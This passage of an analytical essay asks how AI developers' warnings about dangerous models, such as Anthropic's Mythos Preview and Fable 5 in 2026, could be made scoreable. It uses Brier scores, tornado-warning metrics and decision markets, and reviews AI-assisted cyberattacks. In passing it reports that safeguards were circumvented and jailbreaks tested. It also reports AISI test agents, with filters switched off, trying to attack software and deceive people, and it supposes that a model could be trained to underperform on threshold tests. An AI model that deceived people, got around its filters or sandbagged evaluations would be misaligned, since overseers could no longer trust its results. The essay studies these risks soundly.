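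| 12 June | It suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order |
| 1 July | It restores public access to Fable 5 |

Critics call the release a reversal because of the third and fourth rows. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced access for about 150 more organisations, said that nobody had yet built the necessary safeguards. Seven days later the company was selling Fable 5 to the public. Critics such as Marcus suspect that the company used alarm for publicity. They can also point to another possible motive, since Nolan reports that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares on the stock market. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Nolan that it was releasing the model because it had become more confident in its guardrails.

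Defenders reply that Anthropic followed the plan it announced in April to keep Mythos Preview restricted, build safeguards and then release a model of the same class. On 22 May it said it looked forward to a general release "in the near future", once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and had found none, though AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

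The defenders are right about the policy, because the condition was public from the first day. But much of this work must have been under way on 2 June, when Anthropic gave no hint that a launch was a week away. Anthropic had also never said what test the safeguards had to pass, so on 9 June outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had met its condition or relaxed it.

### How much the release could test

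Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic says the workaround exposed no ability unique to the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

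The public had the model for about three days in June, the month some critics cited as calm. Anyone measuring a quiet period should therefore start from 1 July.

Even a longer calm would be only weak evidence against the April warning. The earlier assumptions were that a dangerous model would cause three visible incidents a year without safeguards and that filters would stop 19 in 20 of them. With the filters in place, such a model would cause an expected 0.06 or so incidents over the five months from July to November. If nobody traced an attack to Fable 5 in that time, someone who had thought the unguarded model 30% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate to about 29%.

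The release is a better test of the filters. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. But outsiders can't search those records, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to hope they contain nothing alarming. It has promised to notify the US government when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, which would be a partial check.

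### What the head start achieved

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's update does not give the total number the partners had repaired, but it does give figures for a separate search in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
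|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the unchecked flaws are real and serious as often as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 such flaws, and maintainers had repaired 2% of them. Anthropic points out that it was still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get, and that its count probably missed some repairs. It also admits that it was adding work for maintainers who already had too much. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

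Companies can repair their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, which used the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main shortage was therefore of people to check and repair flaws, and giving more organisations Mythos Preview would not have solved it by itself.

A repair also protects only those who install it, and until they do, attackers can use it to find the flaw. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. When Fable 5 came out, 18 days after Anthropic's count, many of the flaws in open-source software were probably still unfixed, so the public was relying on both Anthropic's filters and the repairs.

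Later figures are more encouraging. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than 1,000 flaws in October. Glasswing doesn't account for all of these fixes, since defenders were by then using other companies' models to find flaws too.

### How soon rivals caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, a little over three weeks after the announcement. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

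With only ten attempts each, a difference of one success means very little. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.5 had seemed so close partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. On newer, harder tests, Mythos Preview was much better at writing attacks. GPT-5.5 had nearly, but not fully, caught up with it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and gave less restricted versions only to defenders it had vetted. Because of those guardrails, the quiet public release tested the warning no better than Fable 5's did. This weakens an argument that Epoch AI attributes to sceptics, that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview and yet its launch caused no catastrophe.

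The sceptics' comparison is a stronger argument against withholding the model. If a rival could nearly match Mythos Preview within a month, Anthropic alone could not keep such skills from attackers for long. The delay was useful only because OpenAI was careful too, and neither company could count on every later developer being careful. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

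Open-weight models were the most obvious way for that to happen, because nobody can force a filter on someone running a downloaded copy. Lawfare describes tests of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released one to two months after the American models it was compared with. It was competitive on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports AISI's view that open models could soon have cyber skills like those of Mythos.

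By December the best models were well beyond the level that had worried Anthropic in April. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had beaten AISI's hardest range, which had no deliberately planted flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For much of the autumn, the release of Fable 5 looked quiet. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, the head of the NCSC warned that an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks might come within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts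 had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

Then, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 3 November, a person could fairly have called the summer's releases quiet, although by the NCSC's account the rise had already begun.

Victims and investigators may have needed time to report the attacks and recognise the use of AI. The two statements may also describe different things. The earlier one was about attackers exploiting the many flaws that AI had newly uncovered, whereas the attacks the NCSC described in late November used old, familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gives the NCSC's examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, either of which might once have gone unnoticed for years.

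The NCSC mainly blames *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs originally built to test a client's defences, which direct AI models through an attack with little human help. Attackers combine them with cheap, capable open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, adjust immediately after failures, and cost little to run. But they are easy to detect, at least for now, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

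The most prominent framework is ARTEX, developed in China. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) explains that it automates hacking, even for people with minimal computer skills. Martin reports that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using ARTEX, and that it was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

### Which models the attackers used

The best-documented case is a series of attacks on South Korean banks, which The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates to late September and early October. The attacks exposed customers' personal data and card information, and some caused outages. The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's files on publicly accessible servers. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026)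 confirms that the campaign resulted in data theft.

News coverage prominently mentioned Anthropic's products. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) names the suspect's tools as ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code. But Claude Code is a program that can also use other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker used two more models, China's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, for additional Claude Code sessions. Nobody has said which model was used in the other Claude Code sessions, so the evidence doesn't show whether Fable 5 was used.

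CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes spies who used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. In November, the NCSC named six frameworks but no AI models. Illegal resellers make attribution even harder, because a developer may see only the reseller's account, not the person using it.

The autumn was eventful, but that doesn't settle whether the release of Fable 5 was quiet. The models that investigators have named in these two campaigns came from other companies, so the attackers could have done much the same if Fable 5 had never existed.

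### Accidents during testing

Several other incidents in 2026 involved leading models but did not result from a public release. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems belonging to other people during security tests. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

One of these incidents happened in AISI's own tests. UKTN (2026) reports that AISI found agents trying to attack software that other programs depend on and to deceive real people. AISI said it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the most the models could do. The public could not buy the models in that form, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

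These incidents can't fairly be counted as harm from Fable 5 or as successes for the April warning, because Anthropic had warned about people misusing such models. They do show that withholding a model from the public is a limited precaution, since the developer still runs it internally and gives it to testers, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### Whether the attacks bear out the warning

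In April Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, AI could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". The NCSC's account supports the claim about frequency, though it gives no figure for the rise. The evidence that attacks became more destructive is weaker. Anthropic's announcement had stressed models that discover unknown flaws, but in the cases the NCSC describes, cheaper models used security gaps that the owners had left open.

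These attacks make it harder to dismiss the danger of an unguarded Mythos-class model the way people came to dismiss the danger of GPT-2. In 2026, criminals and spies started using AI hacking tools within months, and some would surely have used Mythos Preview if Anthropic had let anyone download it in April.

Sceptics can also use the same evidence. If attackers can steal a bank's customer data by using weaker models and exploiting old mistakes, a better model would add less to ordinary crime than Anthropic implied. It would mainly increase the danger to well-defended systems that weaker models can't get into.

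## What a warning must state before it can be scored

Anthropic and its sceptics can both cite the attacks of autumn 2026 in their favour, because Anthropic never said in April how many attacks would prove it right, how severe they would have to be, or by when they would have to happen. A *scoreable warning* is precise enough that a third party could later judge how accurate it was. Such a warning could fit in a paragraph, but neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in April 2026 issued one.

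### What to write down beforehand

A developer needs to settle seven things before anyone knows the outcome.

1. The harmful event. A warning that people might "misuse" a model comes true the first time a teenager writes an insulting poem with it.
2. How bad the event must be. Some spammers will try any text generator, so a warning of "spam" would come true after almost every release. The threshold should be well above what happens without the model, so somebody has to measure that first.
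3. A time window. Without one, supporters of the warning can always say that the harm is still to come. A few months may do for spam, but a break-in that takes a year to prepare needs longer.
4. A probability. "Could" fits a 1% chance and a 60% chance, and a developer might reasonably release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second.
5. The release it assumes. A forecast about weights that anyone can download doesn't apply to a filtered service. A forecast about April may not apply in June either, once defenders have repaired more software.
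6. Who will look for the harm, and how. Preferably this is someone other than the developer, and they should estimate how much they would miss.
7. What would count against the warning. One quiet release can't refute a 5% forecast, so the forecaster should say which results would lower the estimate and by how much. Doing so also answers the charge that no result could ever count against caution.

The hypothetical developer who predicted that email-fraud losses would double within six months of a release stated the first three but gave no probability. If losses stayed flat, readers would know that the doubling hadn't happened, but not whether the developer had been foolish to worry about it.

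### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

| Forecast of serious harm | Score after a quiet year | Score after serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

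A single quiet year counts against the person who said 60%, but it only slightly favors the person who said there was no danger over the one who said 5%.

Over many releases, the Brier score rewards honesty because it is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they believe. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with paying an expert a flat $5, which gives the expert no reason to lie but no reason to be accurate either. If the true chance of harm is 5%, a forecast of 5% will score 0.0475 on average, where lower is better, while a forecast of 0% will score 0.05 and a forecast of 60% will score 0.35. Compared with the honest forecaster, someone who always says 0% gains 0.0025 with each quiet release but loses 0.0975 at the first release that causes harm, which cancels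 the gains from 39 quiet releases.

It takes many quiet releases to show that a 5% forecast of harm is too high. Scientists usually start to doubt a hypothesis when it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. If each release independently had a 5% chance of causing harm, the chance that all of them would be quiet is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of releases, which first falls below 5% at 59 releases. A 60% forecast reaches that threshold after four quiet releases, and a 2% forecast after 149.

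GPT-2 and Mythos Preview account for two warnings in seven years. At that rate, collecting 59 warnings would take about two centuries. Developers could shorten this by pooling their records, or by also forecasting smaller and more frequent events, such as how many attempts at misuse their filters will block in the first month. Forecasts about the same model aren't independent, but a developer that got most of them wrong would learn something about its judgement without waiting for a disaster.

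### How weather services score their warnings

Tornado forecasters get much more practice. The US National Weather Service recorded about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) explains how the service scores its warnings. The hit rate, officially the "probability of detection", is the share of each tornado's path that lay inside a current warning, averaged over all the year's tornadoes. The service aims for a hit rate of at least 72% and a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%.

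A public agency can meet its official goal for false alarms even when seven in ten of its tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado. From 2011 it met that goal in nine years out of 12, but it kept missing its goals for detecting tornadoes and for warning people early enough. A forecaster can nearly always detect more tornadoes by accepting more false alarms, or reduce false alarms by missing more tornadoes. Issuing a warning for every dark cloud would catch almost every tornado, and issuing no warnings would eliminate false alarms.

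A developer that judged risks perfectly would have a far worse false-alarm ratio than the weather service. Suppose it warns whenever the chance of serious harm is at least 2%, the threshold in the earlier example of expected losses. Of its next 1,000 models, 900 have a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm and 100 have a 5% chance. If it released them all anyway, an average of five of the 100 models it warned about would cause harm, as would about one of the other 900. Its hit rate would be about 85%, but 95% of its warnings would be false alarms. A model exactly at the 2% threshold would cause no serious harm 49 times in 50.

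Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which covers Canada, also uses a score called bias. A bias above 1 means that forecasters warn too much, and 1 is usually considered best. With 100 warnings for about six harmful models, the careful developer would score about 17. That standard doesn't suit a danger whose possible loss is many times the loss from caution. To meet even the American goal of 71%, the developer would have to warn only about models with at least a 29% chance of harm, and so would never warn at all.

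The hit rate also depends on models that nobody warned about. If a developer makes forecasts only for the models it considers dangerous, outsiders can count its false alarms but not the dangers it missed. It should therefore publish a forecast for every major release, including the ones it considers safe.

Definitions have to stay the same too. In October 2007 the weather service replaced county-wide warnings with warnings for a storm's likely path and changed its scoring at the same time. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, which covers 1986 to 2016, had to use measures that work consistently across such changes. Bewley and colleagues found that the public definition of lead time, one of the official scores, was inaccurate, and that the agency had no official measure of whether its warnings reduced deaths. Good scores therefore don't prove that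 a warning was useful.

### The release that nobody makes

If a developer takes its own warning seriously and withholds the model, nobody can compare the forecast with a result.

Researchers have studied this difficulty in *decision markets*. In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on a future event and the odds serve as a forecast. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed running a separate market for each option a decision-maker has, using the forecasts to choose one, and cancelling all bets on the others.

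Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance and wind a two-in-five chance. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, cancels the bets on solar, and pays nothing for the correction. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a reward. The company has then made the worse investment, and the lie about wind is never scored because the bets on wind are cancelled.

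An adviser on AI releases could do the same. Suppose the adviser privately thinks that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm but says 60%, and the developer withholds the model, so the forecast is never scored. If the adviser had said 5% and the developer had released the model, the adviser would have scored 0.9025 if it caused serious harm. An adviser who cares only about their record may therefore do best to exaggerate the risk enough that the developer withholds the model.

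Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can ensure experts do best by reporting their beliefs honestly only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, experts lose nothing by misreporting their beliefs about it. The decision-maker must therefore choose at random among all the options, and give the score extra weight when an unlikely option is chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will neglect any question that they know the assistant never marks. They have reason to prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and the rarely marked ones count for more.

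The chance of release can be very small. In the earlier example, the expected loss is 50 if a model with a 5% chance of harm is released and 35 if it is withheld, so releasing it one time in 100 would add only 0.15 to the average loss. Even so, the public would be unlikely to accept being deliberately exposed to danger to keep a forecaster honest. The method would also be slow, since it would take about 5,900 warnings to get 59 releases to score.

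*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market through ordinary trading, with the same average payoffs. Chen and colleagues also describe how to avoid drawing lots by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying the expert more for better outcomes. That can lead to the right decision, but it provides no forecast to score.

A developer can instead use a lottery to allocate something less dangerous than a public release, such as early access for defenders. In June 2026 Anthropic had about 200 partners and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools for cyberdefence. If it had chosen some of the next partners by lot from those who qualified, researchers could later have compared break-ins at the organisations that got early access and those that didn't. They would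 have learned how much early access protects defenders, but not what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview if it had been released without safeguards.

### What can stand in for the missing release

Since the developer can't observe the release it decided against, it has to test parts of the forecast in other ways.

Claims about capability are the easiest to score. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public test of writing attacks was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. By late May, two academic groups had built harder tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 known and repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model gets the flawed version and the repair, and has to write an attack. A program grades the attack, so the result doesn't depend on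 anyone's opinion. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model gained full control in any case under the same conditions, though one rival did in two cases with its own special software.

The second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 repaired flaws in widely used software and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview wrote a working attack on the intended flaw 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. But in this version of the test the researchers switched off some defences that real systems use, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks would work outside the laboratory.

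Such tests also help in wording a warning so that outsiders can check it. An outsider can't say whether another company's model is "Mythos-class", but anyone with the test can check whether it gains full control in at least 20 of the 41 cases.

Trials with people show what a model adds to human skill. Researchers could give 100 novices the model and another 100 novices an older one, and ask both groups to break into the same simulated company. If 30 succeeded in the first group and five in the second, the developer would have good evidence that the model helps beginners. Cornell ran a simpler kind of trial in 2019, testing whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. Neither kind can show how many people want to rob a bank or flood a forum, which is what OpenAI got wrong.

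The release of a comparable model by another developer is closer to the release the warning was about, and a developer can't prevent this test by withholding its own model. The test is still imperfect because defenders will have had longer to prepare by then.

Finally, a developer can forecast when its rivals will catch up. This tests whether delay could have achieved much, not whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic has made forecasts of this kind. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected "Mythos-level" models to be widely available in six to 12 months. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would have Mythos-class models. The window for that forecast opened on 2 December 2026 and closes on 2 June 2027.

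The two forecasts sound alike, but one could come true without the other, because a company can have a model without making it available, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also did not say how many companies count as "many", or whether it would have been wrong if they had caught up in three months. Outsiders could score a forecast that gave a 70% chance that at least three other companies will have passed a threshold of 20 cases on ExploitBench by 2 June 2027. The probability, the number of companies and the threshold are invented for illustration.

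### The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

Marked against the list, the two original warnings look like this.

| What to state | OpenAI on GPT-2, February 2019 | Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | Four broad kinds of misuse | More frequent and destructive cyberattacks |
| Severity | "At scale" | "Severe" |
| Time window | None | "Not be long" before such abilities spread |
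| Probability | None | None |
| Form of release | Full model for anyone to download (implied) | Abilities spreading to less careful developers |
| Observer and method | None | Public report within 90 days, but on repairs and lessons, not attacks |
| What would count against it | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

OpenAI promised to discuss the subject again in six months, but that promise did not specify when the harm was expected. In May 2019 it said that its release decisions also took account of "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". OpenAI was right that counting visible cases would miss some misuse, but without a stated method, experts can infer almost anything about uses that nobody can observe.

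OpenAI didn't retract its warning by releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 later, either. Solaiman and colleagues list several reasons for publishing them, including the minimal evidence of misuse and what OpenAI had learned about the models' benefits. A developer may release a model because it now expects greater benefits, even if it thinks the danger is the same.

OpenAI could have written something like this in February 2019. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

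> If we publish the full GPT-2 this month, there is a 20% chance that within a year people will use it to post at least a million fake reviews or comments on the 20 largest English-language websites that accept them. Two university teams will estimate the number from samples and plant machine-written posts to find out how many they miss. If we publish smaller versions first and the teams estimate fewer than 10,000 such posts in six months, we will lower our forecast for the full model to 5%.

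The first sentence could not have been scored, because OpenAI did not publish the full model that month. But the teams could have checked the last sentence while the full model was still unavailable. Weiss's 1,001 comments on an American government website might have counted towards the total if the site had been on the list, and nobody would have had to argue about whether they were a flood.

For Mythos Preview, a scoreable warning could refer to another developer's release. Anthropic could have written this one at the end of May, once ExploitBench existed. Again, the thresholds and probabilities are invented.

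> If, before June 2027, anyone publishes the weights of a model that gains full control in at least 20 of ExploitBench's 41 cases, there is a 40% chance that in the following 12 months attackers will use it in at least 100 break-ins that each cost the victim more than $10 million. The NCSC and two security companies will count these break-ins and report how many large break-ins they could not trace. If they trace at least half of all large break-ins and find fewer than ten that involved the model, we will lower our forecast for the next such model to 10%.

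This version counts break-ins because they would add too little to the total cost of cybercrime to be noticed. In its April announcement, Anthropic put that cost at perhaps $500 billion a year and said it was hard to estimate. A hundred break-ins at $10 million each would add $1 billion, or 0.2%. If nobody publishes such a model before June 2027, the forecast lapses, and Anthropic can't count it as a success.

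### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News reports described them differently. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. He said they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

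This statement about the filters warns specifically about a public release of a more capable model with Anthropic's current filters. In his remarks about the pause, Amodei did not say how the standard would be measured, when the pause would end, how probable harm was, or what kind of misuse worried Anthropic most. According to Ortutay, he said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. A precaution can be reasonable without such an incident, but outsiders then have less to examine.

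The pause is nevertheless easier to test than the April warning was. Anthropic claims that a filter isn't good enough, and testers can check that without a public release by attacking the old and new filters on the same model and comparing the results. CyberScoop reports that the company has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, "employee-like access", so people who could run this test already have access. A scoreable announcement might have read as follows, with invented numbers.

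> Outside testers got working attack code past our current filters in 6 of 200 independent attempts. We will release the model when an outside team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. With the current filters, we estimate a 4% chance that someone will use the model within six months to cause more than $100 million of damage. With filters that pass the test, we estimate a 1% chance. If the evaluators find that attackers can already get equally good help from models on sale elsewhere, we will say that the pause was unnecessary.

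If 300 attempts in a row failed, testers could probably rule out a success rate much above 1%, by the rule of three. In the last sentence, Anthropic would say in advance how its decision could turn out to be mistaken. Outsiders could score almost everything in the statement, but the 4% would remain hard to score because they couldn't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in November.

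### Capability thresholds

Some developers have written policies that set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger precautions. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that under Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company measures categories of risk as its models grow and must adopt stricter security and deployment measures as the models reach certain points.

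A threshold of this kind meets some of the listed requirements. It identifies a type of harm, links it to a testable ability, and makes release conditional on safeguards. If the test is public, outsiders can check whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the developer then did what it promised. But Amodei's description includes no estimate of how likely the harm is, no period in which to expect it, and no number of incidents that would show the threshold is too low or too high. A threshold is a rule for when to act, so a company can follow it without making a forecast.

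A threshold may also fail to cover the danger that a warning describes. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though it said its safety policy did not require this. Someone who looked only at the policy would have had nothing to score.

Amodei now wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland also thinks governments should have the power to block models, but doubts that they can avoid contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment. That is probably right, and it is a reason to write the judgements down. Each time a model crosses a threshold, the developer could add a forecast of what would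 follow a release with and without the required precautions. If several companies used the same thresholds, their records could be pooled, and collecting 59 cases might take years instead of centuries.

In the same essay, Amodei proposes that companies disclose serious incidents that people attribute to their models. These disclosures would help supply the sixth item on the list, the observer, which thresholds leave out. A government that received such reports from every company could compare them with the forecasts.

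### False precision, secrecy and gaming

Many people will object that nobody knows whether the chance of harm is 2% or 10%, and that stating a number makes a guess look like a measurement. After seeing how the GPT-2 forecast turned out, Clark prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to policies that depend on one confident forecast.

That is sensible advice for choosing policies, but a developer with a finished model still has to release it or hold it back. If it withholds the model because of the danger, it is acting as if the chance of harm were high enough to justify what people lose by not having the model. Leaving out the number only makes that judgement harder to check. A developer that is unsure can give a range. If withholding is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 2%, a range of 3% to 10% supports withholding, while a range of 0.5% to 10% shows that the evidence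 doesn't settle whether to withhold. The developer would also have to pick one number within the range so that the warning could be scored.

Amodei has a different reason to be wary of probabilities. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. His objection applies to a single number for "the risk of AI", but not to a forecast that states the form of release and the safeguards, since such a forecast can give one probability with the filters and another without them.

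A precise number can also be impossible to score. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is useful for deciding whether such delays are worthwhile, but nobody can observe when those capabilities would have arrived without the delay.

A developer may also have a practical reason to keep a detailed warning secret, since criminals could learn from it which attack to try, or that defenders are unlikely to notice it. Anthropic faced this problem with the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and published cryptographic hashes of its reports instead. A developer could do the same with a forecast, but a hash of "5%" alone wouldn't hide it, because anyone could hash all 101 whole percentages and see which one matched. The developer would have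 to add a long random string to the forecast before hashing it, and reveal the string later. The developer could still cheat by publishing one hash for 5% and another for 60%, then revealing only the forecast that looked better. Depositing a single forecast with an outside body, such as the AI Security Institute, would prevent that.

The most serious objection is that developers would game the scores. A company could set the severity threshold so high that no release would reach it, forecast a 0% chance and build up a perfect record. It could also train its model to do badly on the tests that define a threshold, or tell flattering stories about its past caution. In the same talk, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure the model was safe. The delay may have been wise and costly, but an account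 given afterwards can't count in a forecasting record.

Scoring rules like Brier's make honesty the best strategy only for forecasters who care about nothing except their score. Chen and colleagues cite Craig Boutilier's work on experts who also care what the decision-maker does, and so have a reason to mislead unless someone compensates them. AI developers have such an interest. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its shares jumped on news of the pause, according to the full headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have welcomed the caution or the hint of a powerful new model. Either way, a poor Brier score matters very little to a company compared with a change in its share price.

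An outside body could reduce the gaming by choosing the events, the thresholds and the observers, so that the developer supplied only the probabilities. It could also ask independent forecasters for probabilities before it saw the developer's. If the developer said 30% and the forecasters, with access to the same tests, said 3%, the public would have reason to question the warning as soon as it came out, before any release.
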